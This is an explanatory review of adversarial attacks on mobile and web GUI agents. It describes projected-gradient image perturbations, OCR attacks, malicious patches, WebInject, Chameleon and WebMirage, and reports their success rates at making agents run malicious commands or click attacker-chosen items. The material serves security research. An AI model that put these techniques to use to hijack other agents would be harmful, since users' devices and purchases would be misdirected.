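# White-box and black-box attacks on AI agents: how practical are gradient-based attacks on deployed systems?

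## What an attacker can know about an agent and what it can change

An AI agent is a system in which a language model observes its environment, chooses actions and carries them out through software. A GUI agent does this through a graphical user interface, usually by reading screenshots and issuing taps, clicks and text. A mobile agent is a GUI agent that operates a phone. Most GUI agents rely on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text.

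Ordinary consumers can now use such agents. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) described letting Google's assistant handle grocery shopping, food orders and rides on a phone from the previous year's range. In September 2026, ByteDance launched a consumer version of its Doubao phone assistant, with a beta function that performs multi-step tasks across apps through simulated taps (Ma, 2026, *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*).

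Anyone who can place something on the screen can try to attack an agent that acts on what the screen shows. The crudest attacks use readable instructions or fake buttons, while the least visible change an image's pixels by amounts a person does not notice. To find such a change, an attacker normally computes gradients, which show how a small shift in each pixel would change the model's output. This computation uses the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and outsiders rarely have those for a commercial agent. How practical these attacks are therefore depends on what the attacker knows about the agent and how much of the screen the attacker can change.

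### From screenshot to tap

Suppose a user tells the agent to open the Chrome browser. The agent's software takes a screenshot and combines it with text. In *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026), the Android agent runs on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and its input contains a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's task, a written history of earlier steps and the latest screenshot as a PNG file. PNG preserves every pixel value, so even a faint change to the screen reaches the next stage intact.

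Some agents run helper models over the screenshot before the VLM chooses an action. *Mobile-Agent-v2* (2024), built around OpenAI's GPT-4V, uses an optical character recognition (OCR) model to read text, a detector to locate icons and a small VLM to describe them. Agents used such helpers because VLMs of that period could not give exact tap positions, according to *Security Matrix for Multimodal Agents on Mobile Devices* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). In the earlier MobileAgent, the VLM would output an instruction to open "Chrome", and the OCR tool would search the screen for that word and take the first match as the place to tap.

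Other agents draw numbered boxes around the buttons and let the VLM pick a number. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) reproduces such a prompt from AndroidWorld, a public set of Android test tasks. The model gets the plain screenshot and a copy with numbered boxes, and must return its action in JSON, a structured text format. Agents can also read the view hierarchy, the phone's own list of interface elements, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains. But agents that work from the picture now lead the mobile benchmarks. *MobileExplorer* (2026) cites GUI-Owl and MAI-UI as strong agents that rely on screenshots. If a separate OCR model decides the tap position, an attacker may only need to fool that small model, but if the agent has no such helpers, the altered pixels have to fool the VLM itself.

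The VLM answers in text. The Gemini-based agent's reply contains a description of the screen, a progress summary, the next action in words and one executable function call. A parser, which is ordinary software with no learned components, extracts the call. *Imagine to Act* (2026) describes an agent that has only eight actions to choose from, including typing, swiping and pressing a system button. The agent's software may send a tap through Android Debug Bridge, which developers use to control a phone from a computer, or through the accessibility services that Android offers to apps. Agents built in by the phone's manufacturer can use privileged system interfaces. The software then takes a new screenshot and the cycle starts again.

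Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, wrote the same chain down formally for agents that run desktop computers. In slightly shortened notation:

action = a( f_θ( p, q( l(s, m) ) ) )

Here s is the screenshot, and m is the set of numbered boxes that a screen parser g derives from it. The function l lays the boxes over the screenshot, q resizes the result to the dimensions the VLM accepts, and f_θ is the VLM with weights θ. The text p combines the user's request, the system prompt, the memory of earlier steps and the parser's description of the screen. The function a extracts the command from the VLM's output. An outside attacker can alter only s, and usually only part of it, so the altered pixels must pass through all the other functions before they can cause a tap. Gradients can pass through f_θ and a smooth approximation of q, but not through g. The VLM's output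 must also match one of the strings that a recognises for the agent to act.

Where the VLM runs affects who can see θ. Agents may run entirely on the phone, but *Mind the Gap* describes cloud-backed agents as more common. One reason, given in *MobileExplorer*, is that VLMs respond slowly on phone hardware, and the delay grows rapidly with model size. If the agent is cloud-backed, an attacker who takes the phone apart won't find the weights. But the provider may be running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

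### What the attacker knows

Security researchers sort attackers into three settings by what they know about the system. Under the broad definition from the US standards agency NIST (2025), a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Work on gradient attacks mostly uses a narrower definition, in which the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients through the model. A black-box attacker has no access to the internals and can at most send inputs and see outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial access, such as to output probabilities, training losses or the weights of one component. According to NIST, researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case, while black-box attacks are the most practical because they use interfaces open to everyone.

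These labels come from research on single models and don't fit agents neatly. The OCR model in *Mobile-Agent-v2* came from ModelScope, a public model-sharing site, while GPT-4V ran on OpenAI's servers. An attacker who downloads the OCR model has white-box access to that component but not to GPT-4V, so the attack on the whole agent is grey-box. A paper could accurately call such an attack white-box or grey-box, so it helps to check which model supplied the gradients.

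### What the attacker controls

An attacker who knows a model's weights still needs a way to get malicious input to the agent, so NIST lists capabilities separately from knowledge. The two capabilities that matter most here are control over the data a finished model receives and query access, which is the ability to submit inputs and observe the answers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) likewise treats an adversary's position as a separate dimension from knowledge, goal and persistence. The weakest position in that scheme is that of an outsider who can only add content to the agent's environment.

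Yang and colleagues considered app icons, wallpapers and web pages as content an attacker could control on a phone. *MIRAGE* (2026) restricts the attacker to user-written content displayed in an app, such as product reviews, and rules out any change to the agent, the app or the operating system.

| What the attacker controls | Who is in that position | Studied by |
|---|---|---|
| An app's icon or name | The developer of an app on the phone | Yang and colleagues |
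| Wallpaper | Someone whose picture the user downloads | Yang and colleagues; Aichberger and colleagues |
| A product photo | A seller in a shopping app | Yang and colleagues |
| A comment or review | Anyone with an account | *MIRAGE* |
| A whole web page | The site's owner | Yang and colleagues |

Papers often call an attack "realistic" without separating what the attacker knows from what it can change. Aichberger and colleagues' attacker controls only a patch of the screen, such as an image in a social-media post, but their optimisation requires θ. In early black-box attacks on image classifiers, the attacker knew nothing about the model's internals but controlled every pixel of the input. The attacker in *MIRAGE* has little knowledge and little control. Saying that an attack needs "only an image on a web page" specifies what the attacker must be able to change, but not what it must know.

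An attacker's position also limits what it can prepare for. A seller who uploads a product photo does not know what the user will request, what else will be on the screen or how many steps the agent will have taken before seeing it, so a change to the photo that works on one screenshot may fail on the next.

### Four ways to attack without the weights

Black-box attacks are a broad category. *SoK* (Suya, 2023), a systematisation of attacks on image classifiers, objects that papers use the term for quite different attackers. It proposes sorting attacks by how detailed the target's feedback is, whether the attacker can query the target interactively, and what additional data the attacker holds. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler division into transfer-based, score-based and decision-based attacks. For agents, it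 helps to add a category for attacks that involve no queries.

A seller of phone cases might want shopping agents to pick its product. It could download an open-weight VLM, use it to compute an altered product photo, and hope that the photo also works on the agent's own model. The downloaded model is called a surrogate, and success on the agent's model is called transfer. If the agent's provider returned numerical scores, such as a probability for each product, the seller could instead use a score-based attack, trying small alterations on the agent's model and keeping those that raise the score of its own case. A seller who sees only which product the agent finally picks has to work from those decisions, and most small alterations will not change the decision, so the seller cannot tell whether they bring it closer to success.

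The seller might also write an instruction in the listing that it expects an agent to obey, then publish the listing and wait. This attack requires no surrogate model or queries, and the seller learns nothing from the victim's agent beforehand.

These categories overlap. An attacker can compute on a surrogate without contacting the target, or query the target first to build a better surrogate. How to classify access to scores is also disputable. Research on classifiers treats scores as ordinary output and therefore as black-box access, but an agent's visible output is an action. If the provider does not expose the probabilities behind that action, an attacker who has them has inside information, and their access is better described as grey-box.

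### Meaning, goals, budgets and success rates

A semantic attack places readable text or recognisable interface elements where the agent will encounter them, for example by printing an instruction to buy the item on a product photo. Semantic attacks can also work without an instruction. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) studies harmless-looking icons, laid over a screenshot, that draw the agent's tap away from the right place. A non-semantic image attack changes pixels in a way that means nothing to a person but still alters what the model does. For example, a shopper sees the same phone case as before, while the agent treats the listing differently.

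Attackers also differ in their goals. In a targeted attack, the seller wants the agent to buy the seller's own case. An untargeted attack succeeds if the agent does anything wrong, such as buying the wrong colour or giving up. Untargeted attacks are generally easier because so many outcomes count as success.

For non-semantic attacks, researchers usually cap the change with a perturbation budget, written ε. For an original image x and an altered image x′, this means ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, so no pixel value may change by more than ε. A common choice is 16/255. In a photo with colour values from 0 to 255, a value of 120 can then become anything from 104 to 136. The cap limits how much each pixel value changes but not how many pixels change, so the same ε gives an attacker far more room on a whole screen than on an icon. Aichberger and colleagues therefore define ε together with the patch the attacker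 controls. Yang and colleagues set no cap for their altered icons because they judged that people would not notice the changes in that setting. A value for ε would not establish whether people notice them either.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Suppose an agent sees the altered photo on 100 shopping trips. It buys the attacker's case on 30 of them, and on another 25 it stalls or buys something else the user did not want. The targeted ASR is 30%, and the untargeted ASR, which also counts the other 25 failures, is 55%.

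Published definitions of the attack success rate (ASR) differ in this way. Wang and colleagues define it as the proportion of altered images that the target model misclassifies, whatever wrong class it chooses. Yang and colleagues average a score over all attempts, with a different scoring rule for each kind of harm. When the attacker wants a particular action, an attempt scores 1 if the agent takes that action and 0 otherwise. When the attacker wants disruption, any departure from the agent's normal action scores 1. When the attacker wants private data, the score is the fraction of the information obtained, so getting two of four pieces scores 0.5. An agent whose replies vary from run to run can depart from its normal action without being attacked, so a disruption rate is hard to interpret without the rate of such departures on clean screens.

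### Where the distinctions come from

Researchers developed most of this vocabulary for attacks on malware detectors and image classifiers, years before people used language models to operate phones. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented at a conference in 2013, separates the adversary's goal, knowledge and capability, using malware hidden in PDF files as its test case. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the trained classifier. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of classifier and the features it uses, but has to collect similar data and train a surrogate, if possible on labels obtained from the target. Both must keep the modified file within a maximum distance of the original, a forerunner of ε. Because of the file format, they can add content to a PDF but cannot feasibly remove any.

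*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that imperceptible changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and called the altered images "adversarial examples". Examples computed for one network often also misled networks with a different structure or different training data. In tests on handwritten digits, images that always fooled the network they were computed for caused error rates between 2% and 87.1% in other networks, depending on the pair of networks.

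*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes a transfer attack on remote services. The attacker could only submit inputs and read the labels returned. It used those labels to train a substitute model, computed adversarial examples on the substitute and sent them to the target. Models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google misclassified 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% of the examples, respectively. Any wrong label counted as a success, and the services had trained these models for the researchers' own accounts.

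Two years later, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, pointed out that commercial systems often restrict attackers further by charging for queries, showing scores for only a few top answers (as Google Cloud Vision did) or showing only labels (as Google Photos did). They measured how limiting the output affects targeted attacks on a standard image classifier, with ε at 0.05, or about 13/255. With full scores, the median attack took 11,550 queries and 99.2% of attacks succeeded. When the attacker saw only the top class and its probability, the median rose to 49,624 queries and the success rate fell to 93.6%. With only the top label, the median was 2.7 million queries and the success rate was 90%. One commercial image service of the time charged at least $2.40 per thousand predictions. At that price, the median attack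 would cost about $28 per image with full scores and about $6,500 with only the top label.

These older success rates come from attacks on classifiers that took a single image, supplied entirely by the attacker, and returned a label. They do not carry over to a mobile agent, which processes the attacker's patch together with a screen and a request that the attacker did not choose, and which must write text that parses as a command. They do show that lacking access to a model's weights has never by itself ruled out attacks that alter pixels.

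### The open question for mobile agents

*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, from April 2026, describes non-semantic perturbations as inapplicable to black-box commercial systems because they depend on white-box gradients. This conclusion follows only if attacks that use surrogate models or queries to the target also fail against agents, which has to be tested experimentally.

Yang and colleagues had put the point more cautiously in the 2025 version of their mobile-agent study. Their general procedure treats the agent as a black box, but their procedure for non-semantic images takes the agent's own OCR models as input and computes gradients through them. They classed this as a white-box setting, called it "less practical", and described black-box attack algorithms for mobile agents as an unexplored and promising research direction.

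## Laboratory attacks that use the model's gradients

The standard way to compute a non-semantic image attack from a model's weights is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image until the model produces the output the attacker wants, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights to get the right output from fixed images.

### Projected gradient descent

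Suppose the seller of phone cases has the weights of a shopping agent's VLM and wants the agent to tap the seller's listing. The seller first writes down the exact text that the VLM would have to produce, such as a tap command with the listing's coordinates. PGD then repeats four operations, often hundreds or thousands of times:

1. Measure the loss. The seller runs the VLM on a screenshot with the current version of the photo and calculates how probable the target text is. A VLM writes one token at a time (a word, part of a word or a digit), so the probability of the whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product. If a three-token command has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the product is 0.01 and the loss is about 4.6. At a loss of zero, the VLM would be certain to write the command.
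2. Find how each pixel affects the loss. Backpropagation, the algorithm that developers also use for training, works backwards from the loss through every layer of the model to the image. It gives the gradient, which contains one number per pixel value showing how fast the loss would rise if that value rose.
3. Take a step. The seller moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Many versions use only the sign of each number, so all values move by the same amount, such as one colour level out of 255.
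4. Clip to ε. Any value that has moved further than ε from the original goes back to the limit, and anything outside the seller's photo goes back to what it was. This is the "projection" in the method's name.

Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, give the update in a form equivalent to this, where δ is the change to the image, L the loss and α the step size:

δ ← clip( δ − α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε )

For an untargeted attack, the minus sign before α becomes a plus, and L measures how far the model is from its correct answer.

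A linear model shows how much the gradient helps. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results to get a score. Changing one value by 16/255 shifts the score by only 0.00006. But an attacker who knows the sign of every weight can move every value in the helpful direction, so all the small shifts add up:

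150,528 × 0.001 × 16/255 ≈ 9.4

If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the shifts cancel. The average effect is zero, and one standard deviation is

√150,528 × 0.001 × 16/255 ≈ 0.024

Knowing the signs therefore makes the change about 388 times as effective, even though both images stay within the same ε. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the model picks the attacker's action, a shift of 9.4 multiplies those odds by about 12,600. A shift of 0.024 raises them by about 2%.

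The example also suggests why such images may fail on other models. If a second model's weights had unrelated signs, the computed change would shift its score no more than random noise would. If 60% of the signs matched, the matches would outnumber the mismatches by a fifth of the total, and the score would shift by about 1.9. Real VLMs are not linear, so the gradient changes as the image changes, and PGD has to recompute it after every step.

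The success of a gradient-based attack also depends on the loss it uses. Ran and Zhao attacked OS-Atlas and UGround, two open-weight models that take a screenshot and an instruction and return a click position as digits on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A wrong hundreds digit moves the click by at least 100 units, while a wrong final digit moves it by at most nine. A standard loss over the tokens ignores this difference. With ε at 16/255 and 100 steps, an attack using the standard loss sent 13.13% of clicks on OS-Atlas and 15.61% on UGround into a region the attacker had chosen. Giving the leading digits more weight raised the rates to 44.86% and 62.67%. The models and ε were the same, so the low rates reflected a poor loss rather than robust models, which is why a failed white-box attack is weak evidence of safety.

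These recent results include phone screenshots, where the weighted loss reached 37.28% on OS-Atlas and 66.76% on UGround. However, the attack altered the entire screenshot, which no outside attacker can do directly, and it targeted models that predict clicks rather than complete agents.

### Making a phone agent misread an icon

In *Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks*, the revised version of their mobile-agent study, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used gradients to attack MobileAgent's OCR rather than its VLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o. MobileAgent relied on OCR to find where to tap. One OCR model marked the regions of the screen that contained text, and another read each region. An icon misread as "Chrome" could therefore make the agent open the wrong app even when GPT-4o had made the right decision.

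The attack had to work on both OCR models, one that locates text and one that reads it. The locating model would not mark a pattern that did not look like text, so the reading model would have no region to read. The researchers therefore put an ordinary word on the icon and used two losses. The first penalised changes to the region that the locating model marked around the word. The second fell as the reading model became more likely to read the word as "Chrome". The procedure alternated between the two losses for up to 1,000 steps. With only one of them, the success rate was zero.

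A person looking at the icon would therefore see a different readable word from the one the agent read. The researchers also tried a simpler attack that needed no gradients, in which they pasted a legitimate app name visibly in the wrong place. They ran both attacks on recorded screens from Android in the Wild, a public dataset of phone tasks.

| Attack on MobileAgent | ASR with gradient-computed pixels | ASR with visible text |
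|---|---|---|
| App icon, to make the agent choose the attacker's app | 38.30% | 35.16% |
| Wallpaper, to make the agent take an action the attacker wants | 46.32% | 68.48% |
| Wallpaper, to disrupt the agent (denial of service) | 47.31% | 72.63% |

Visible text did about as well on icons and much better on wallpapers. There were 108 icon tasks and 200 wallpaper tasks, but none of the six rates equals a whole number of successes out of those totals, so the number of scored attempts must have been different. If each rate is based on about 100 attempts, chance could easily produce the three-point gap for icons, but probably not the 22- and 25-point gaps for wallpapers.

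The comparison cannot show that gradients are useless against this agent. The main reason to use gradients is to hide the attack from the user, but Yang and colleagues did not compare the two attacks at equal visibility. They set no limit (ε) on how much the pixels could change, and the pasted names were plain to see. A different optimisation procedure might also have raised the gradient-based attack's success rates.

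The test favoured the gradient attack in another respect, because the procedure took the clean screenshot as input. The attacker therefore knew what surrounded the icon or wallpaper when computing the change, which a real publisher of wallpapers would not. Visible text does not have to be fitted to a particular screen, though its position still mattered.

The results also depend heavily on the design of MobileAgent, which dates from 2024. The study included SeeClick, an agent whose fine-tuned VLM looks at the whole screen instead of using separate OCR models. Visible-text attacks on SeeClick succeeded only 2.04% of the time with icons, 10.64% with wallpapers aimed at a particular action and 29.17% with wallpapers aimed at disruption. Yang and colleagues reported gradient-based results only for MobileAgent, so the table doesn't show how the two kinds of attack compare on an agent that locates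 buttons with its VLM. They considered it an open question whether non-semantic images could disrupt a large model's reasoning and produce complex outputs.

### Malicious image patches

Aichberger and colleagues showed that an image attack can make an agent's main vision-language model write out an entire malicious command sequence, at least for open-weight models. One sequence, 33 tokens long, filled up the computer's memory, and the other, 52 tokens long, opened an explicit website. Earlier image attacks on agents, by Wu and colleagues, had worked indirectly by misleading a captioning model that described images to the agent.

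The researchers attacked a desktop agent that used Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision models from 2024. They tested it in Windows Agent Arena, a test environment for computer tasks. They put a patch covering about one seventh of the screen either in the middle of the desktop wallpaper or in the image of the first post in a social-media feed. They set ε, the limit on how much each pixel could change, to 25/255, above the common 16/255. On the wallpaper, they lowered the limit towards the patch's edges, so it averaged about 3/255.

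PGD ran until the model gave every token of the malicious text a probability above 99%. If every token had a probability of exactly 99%, a model sampling from its probabilities would still write a full 33-token text only about 72% of the time, and a 52-token text about 59% of the time. The researchers therefore tested several temperatures, which control how randomly the model picks tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it samples from the original probabilities. An attempt counted as successful only if the output matched the malicious text exactly.

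| Patch computed on | Tested on | ASR at temperature 0 | ASR at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request and one screen | The same request and screen | 100% | 100% |
| One request and one screen | New requests, same screen | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One request and one screen | Same request, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| 12 requests and 12 screens | New requests and new screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| 12 requests and 12 screens | New requests and screens, new screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
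| 12 requests, 12 screens and three VLMs | New requests and screens, same three VLMs | 100% | 93–96% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens and three VLMs | A fourth VLM | 0% | 0% |

The ranges cover both malicious behaviours and both patch locations, except in the last two rows, where the researchers tested only the memory attack with the patch on the desktop.

A patch computed for a single screen failed on any other screen. The VLM processes a patch together with its surroundings, so moving a few desktop icons was enough to break the attack. The researchers solved this problem by optimising over many screens. They combined 12 user requests with 12 screens and drew eight of the 144 pairs at random for each step, so PGD had to find a change that worked in all of them. At temperature 0, the resulting patches succeeded every time on requests and screens that the researchers had held back.

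Replacing the screen parser weakened the attack but did not stop it. The researchers had computed the patches at the start of a task, so they also tested them later in a task, when the prompt contained a record of earlier actions. They let the agent browse to the social-media site, then placed the patch on held-back screenshots of the site. At temperature 0, the attack succeeded 42% of the time for one behaviour and 67% for the other.

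This reliability required a lot of computation. A patch for a single screen took up to 600 steps on the desktop and 3,000 on social media. The joint patches, each covering eight request-and-screen pairs, took about 20,000 and 28,000 steps, and the patch for three VLMs took about 74,000. All the experiments ran on one machine with eight Nvidia A100 processors. That hardware is expensive, but a university group or a well-funded criminal could afford it.

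More optimisation steps did not make the patch work on a model left out of the optimisation. The researchers had optimised it on three VLMs: the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision model, its instruction-tuned version and the instruction-tuned 90-billion-parameter model. The patch never succeeded at any temperature against the 90-billion-parameter model before instruction tuning, a close sibling of one of those three, though it did make the malicious text slightly more likely. Success required an exact match of 33 tokens, which is a strict test, so the patch might have caused some other mistake that was not counted.

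Ran and Zhao's newer attack transferred a little between models, though rarely in its targeted form. Changes computed on OS-Atlas redirected 3.37% of UGround's clicks to the chosen region, and changes computed on UGround redirected 8.71% of OS-Atlas's clicks. The targeted attack succeeds if the click lands anywhere inside the region, which is much easier than making a model reproduce a long command word for word.

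The "new screens" in Aichberger and colleagues' tests were also less varied than those a real attacker would face. Icons never covered the patch on the wallpaper, and the post containing the patch was always first in the feed. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) attacked newer open-weight models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with patches that reached the agents through real web pages. They separately tested whether a patch still works when it moves. It produced the attacker's text in 11 of 12 attempts at its intended position, but in none of 96 attempts at eight nearby positions. They had computed the patch for that one position, so the result does not rule out a patch that tolerates movement, but an attacker would have to vary the position during optimisation, just as Aichberger and colleagues varied the screens.

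### WebInject and control of the whole page

A website's owner can avoid much of this uncertainty because they decide what surrounds every image. *WebInject* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker controls the page's source code and has the VLM's weights. Injected code reads the pixels of the rendered page, adds the computed change and displays the altered picture. The original buttons and links stay on top but become transparent, so the page still works for a human visitor.

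The image that the agent receives differs slightly from the page's pixels, because the computer converts the colours to the display's colour profile and the agent's software resizes the screenshot before it reaches the VLM. Gradients could not pass through either operation, so the researchers trained a small neural network to imitate the colour conversion and replaced the resizing with a differentiable version. They then ran PGD for 2,500 steps with ε at 16/255, summing the loss over a set of likely user requests, displays and invented action histories.

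The tests covered five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025: UI-TARS, Phi-4, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. An attack succeeded only if the model returned a click on the exact coordinates the attacker had chosen. The attack success rate was between 96.3% and 97.5% on all five models. In the example the paper highlights, rewording the user's request reduced the success rate against Gemma 3 on a set of synthetic blog pages only slightly, from 98.8% to 95.7%.

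Deceptive pop-ups with readable instructions did far worse than the pixel changes, and the best version for each model succeeded between 6.2% and 34.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues' wallpaper tests showed the opposite pattern, but the readable text had to do less there. On MobileAgent it only had to match an app's name in an OCR search, whereas the pop-ups had to get a VLM to click on a banner. The pop-ups also used fixed templates, while the pixel changes were optimised for each page, request and model. A better comparison would optimise the readable text to a similar degree.

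The researchers also computed changes directly on screenshots, as earlier attacks had done, and added them to the page without accounting for the colour conversion. This attack had a 0% success rate on all five models. Liu and colleagues also trained their patches on screenshots and published them on web pages, but their attack still worked. Their agents ran in virtual machines, which may have altered the colours less. Whether a faint change survives therefore depends on the computer that takes the screenshot. Neither study tested phones.

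Control of the whole page is a strong assumption, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold for highly trusted sites such as Amazon. An attacker with that control also gains less from the attack, because someone who writes a page's code can redirect visitors without waiting for the agent to click. Click fraud is a more convincing use, since the owner of a page earns money when visitors click on its advertisements. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to a single image on someone else's page but still assumes access to the model's weights.

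Wang and colleagues did not test closed commercial models. They explained that an attack usually has to be optimised over several surrogate models to transfer well, and they lacked the computing power for that. Their high success rates therefore apply to agents whose exact VLM the attacker has downloaded.

### What a white-box experiment establishes

A successful white-box attack proves that some image within the stated ε and area makes the model produce the attacker's output. A developer who keeps the weights secret makes such an image harder to find but does not remove the model's weakness.

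For the image to cause harm, several further conditions must hold, including that the agent acts on the model's output. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, with 600 cases across five models, the attacker's target text appeared in 84.5% of cases, the agent's parser recognised the intended action in 47.0%, and the intended change to the computer happened in 20.3%. The patches were computed using the weights of the models under attack, so lack of access does not explain the drop after the first stage.

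The altered pixels also have to reach the model largely intact. When Ran and Zhao applied JPEG compression or blurring to the screenshots, the attack's targeted success rates fell to between 2.25% and 4.55%. The attack had not been optimised to survive either operation, and WebInject's handling of colour conversion suggests that an attacker who expects a particular operation can allow for it. The low rates are therefore weaker evidence that compression or blurring would stop an attacker who prepared for them. The processing also reduced the models' accuracy on clean screenshots by up to 4.95 percentage points.

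The threat also depends on how many deployed agents run models with downloadable weights, and on whether attackers can find images that also work on models they cannot download. Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a success rate of one in a million could compromise hundreds of systems if hundreds of millions of people used AI agents. This holds if the rate is low because agents seldom encounter the patch. But their results suggest that success also depends on which model the agent runs. An agent running one of the targeted models almost always obeyed the patch once it saw it, while an agent running the sibling model never did. A larger audience therefore does not help the attacker if no one who encounters the patch uses a targeted model.

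## Gradient attacks judged by what the agent does

A model can write exactly what an attacker wants without the agent doing it. Liu and colleagues scored the same attacks at three stages and found the widest gap with the open-weight model UI-TARS-1.5. The attacker's text appeared in all 120 cases, but the parser recognised the intended action in only 25.0%, and the computer never ended up in the state the attacker wanted. For Qwen3.5-4B, the three rates were 89.2%, 66.7% and 55.8%. Judging the attacks by text alone would therefore wrongly rank UI-TARS-1.5 as the more vulnerable of the two.

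The attacks failed in different ways. Aguvis-7B often surrounded the command with explanation or left it unfinished, so the parser rejected it. EvoCUA-8B tended to keep inspecting the page instead of acting. Other attempts produced a valid command but failed because the wrong window had focus or the steps ran in the wrong order. The paper also describes the first rate in places as an offline measurement, made before the patch was put on a web page, so part of the later drop may come from how the page was displayed rather than from the parser.

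### Between the altered image and the action

The image that reaches the model is rarely identical to the file the attacker uploaded. A website may shrink and recompress the file, and the browser scales it to fit the page before the agent takes its screenshot. Even saving the file changes it slightly, because the optimisation produces fractional colour values and ordinary image files store whole numbers. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) attacked shopping agents through a single product photo and tested the saved files to account for this rounding.

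Some steps between the image and the agent's action have no usable gradient. Aichberger et al. and Wang et al. approximated resizing and colour conversion, but the parser that reads the model's reply is harder to approximate because a reply either contains a valid command or does not. Attackers therefore usually optimise the image to make the model produce text that should lead to the action.

The attacker's image also takes up little of the screen. Han and colleagues built test pages with four product images of equal size and varied how much of the screenshot each one filled. With ε fixed at 16/255, their attack succeeded 97.4% of the time when the attacker's image covered 10% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 62.8% at 2%.

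Page layouts also change. In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for "Apple" twice on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. The same product image appeared in a different position the second time, among different products and banners.

### How "click 3" can open the wrong product

When an agent numbers the items on a page, the numbers belong to one rendering, meaning one particular display of the page, and can change at the next. Suppose the seller of phone cases prepares an image using the page on the left, and the shop then adds a sponsored listing at the top:

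| Label | When the seller prepares the image | After the page reloads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rival A's case | Sponsored case |
| 2 | Rival B's case | Rival A's case |
| 3 | The seller's case | Rival B's case |
| 4 | Rival C's case | The seller's case |

The seller has optimised the image to make the model write "click 3". After the reload, the model still writes "click 3", but the agent's software looks up label 3 in the new list and opens Rival B's case. The seller now needs the model to write "click 4". A researcher who checks only the model's text would count the attack as a success, although it has sent the customer to a competitor.

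Parsers create a second mismatch, because they discard most of the reply. In an example from Han and colleagues, the agent's software keeps only the element's label, the action and any text to enter, and discards the model's explanation that the user wants a carpet. An attacker who optimises an image to reproduce the full reply puts most of the effort into words that never reach the browser.

### Chameleon and changing pages

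Zhang and colleagues designed an attack called Chameleon for web pages that change. The attacker is an ordinary user who has the weights of the agent's model and can upload one image, but cannot control where it appears or what appears next to it. The researchers used a language model to turn each of six real websites into an empty template. They filled the templates with items collected from the sites, more than 5,000 per site on average, so they could generate a new page for every optimisation step.

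They added a second term to the loss, which decreased as the image drew attention away from the rest of the screenshot. Attention weights determine how strongly each token the model writes draws on each part of its input.

The attack tried to make the model write a command to visit the attacker's chosen web address, and only an exact match counted as a success. With ε at 32/255, twice the common limit, average success across the six sites was 16.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B, 26.2% for UI-TARS-7B-DPO, 32.6% for OS-Atlas-Base-7B and 50.1% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. The researchers' version of Aichberger and colleagues' method, which used 12 screenshots to compute each image, averaged between 5.8% and 11.1% on the same four models.

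The varied pages mattered more than the attention term. When the researchers replaced the generated pages with 100 screenshots collected by hand, success fell by about 16 percentage points on each of the two models they checked. Removing the attention term lowered success by 4.6 points on OS-Atlas and 7.5 on LLaVA.

These rates still describe text written in response to single screenshots. Zhang and colleagues ran one test with a working agent, on a sealed-off copy of a music site. They asked the agent to open the first recommended playlist. It did so when the page contained the clean image, but went to the promotional site when the page contained the altered one. One such run shows that the attack can work from start to finish, but isn't enough to estimate how often it succeeds.

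### WebMirage

Han and colleagues counted a success only when the browser performed the attacker's action on the attacker's item. In their attack, WebMirage, the attacker prepares with full white-box access to the model's weights and the agent's source code. At test time, the attacker controls one image on the page, such as a product thumbnail or profile photo. The attacker cannot alter the page's code, the agent or the user's request, and does not know which label the item will get.

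The researchers tested 2,250 tasks, 1,710 on 13 public websites and 540 on a shopping site in VisualWebArena, a test environment for web agents. On the public sites, they ran two agents, SeeAct and WebVoyager, each with five VLMs. In VisualWebArena, they used a sixth VLM and two ways of listing the page's elements. They kept only tasks that the agent completed without an attack by choosing an item other than the attack's target, so every successful attack changed the agent's decision.

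They compared WebMirage with three earlier attacks, which they adapted to the same goal:

| Attack | What it changes | Average ASR over the four agent set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| EIA | Adds a written instruction to the listing's text | 6.4% |
| VWA-Adv, by Wu and colleagues | Alters the image to change a caption or the model's stated reasoning | 12.1% |
| Chameleon | Alters the image to produce a fixed click command | 17.4% |
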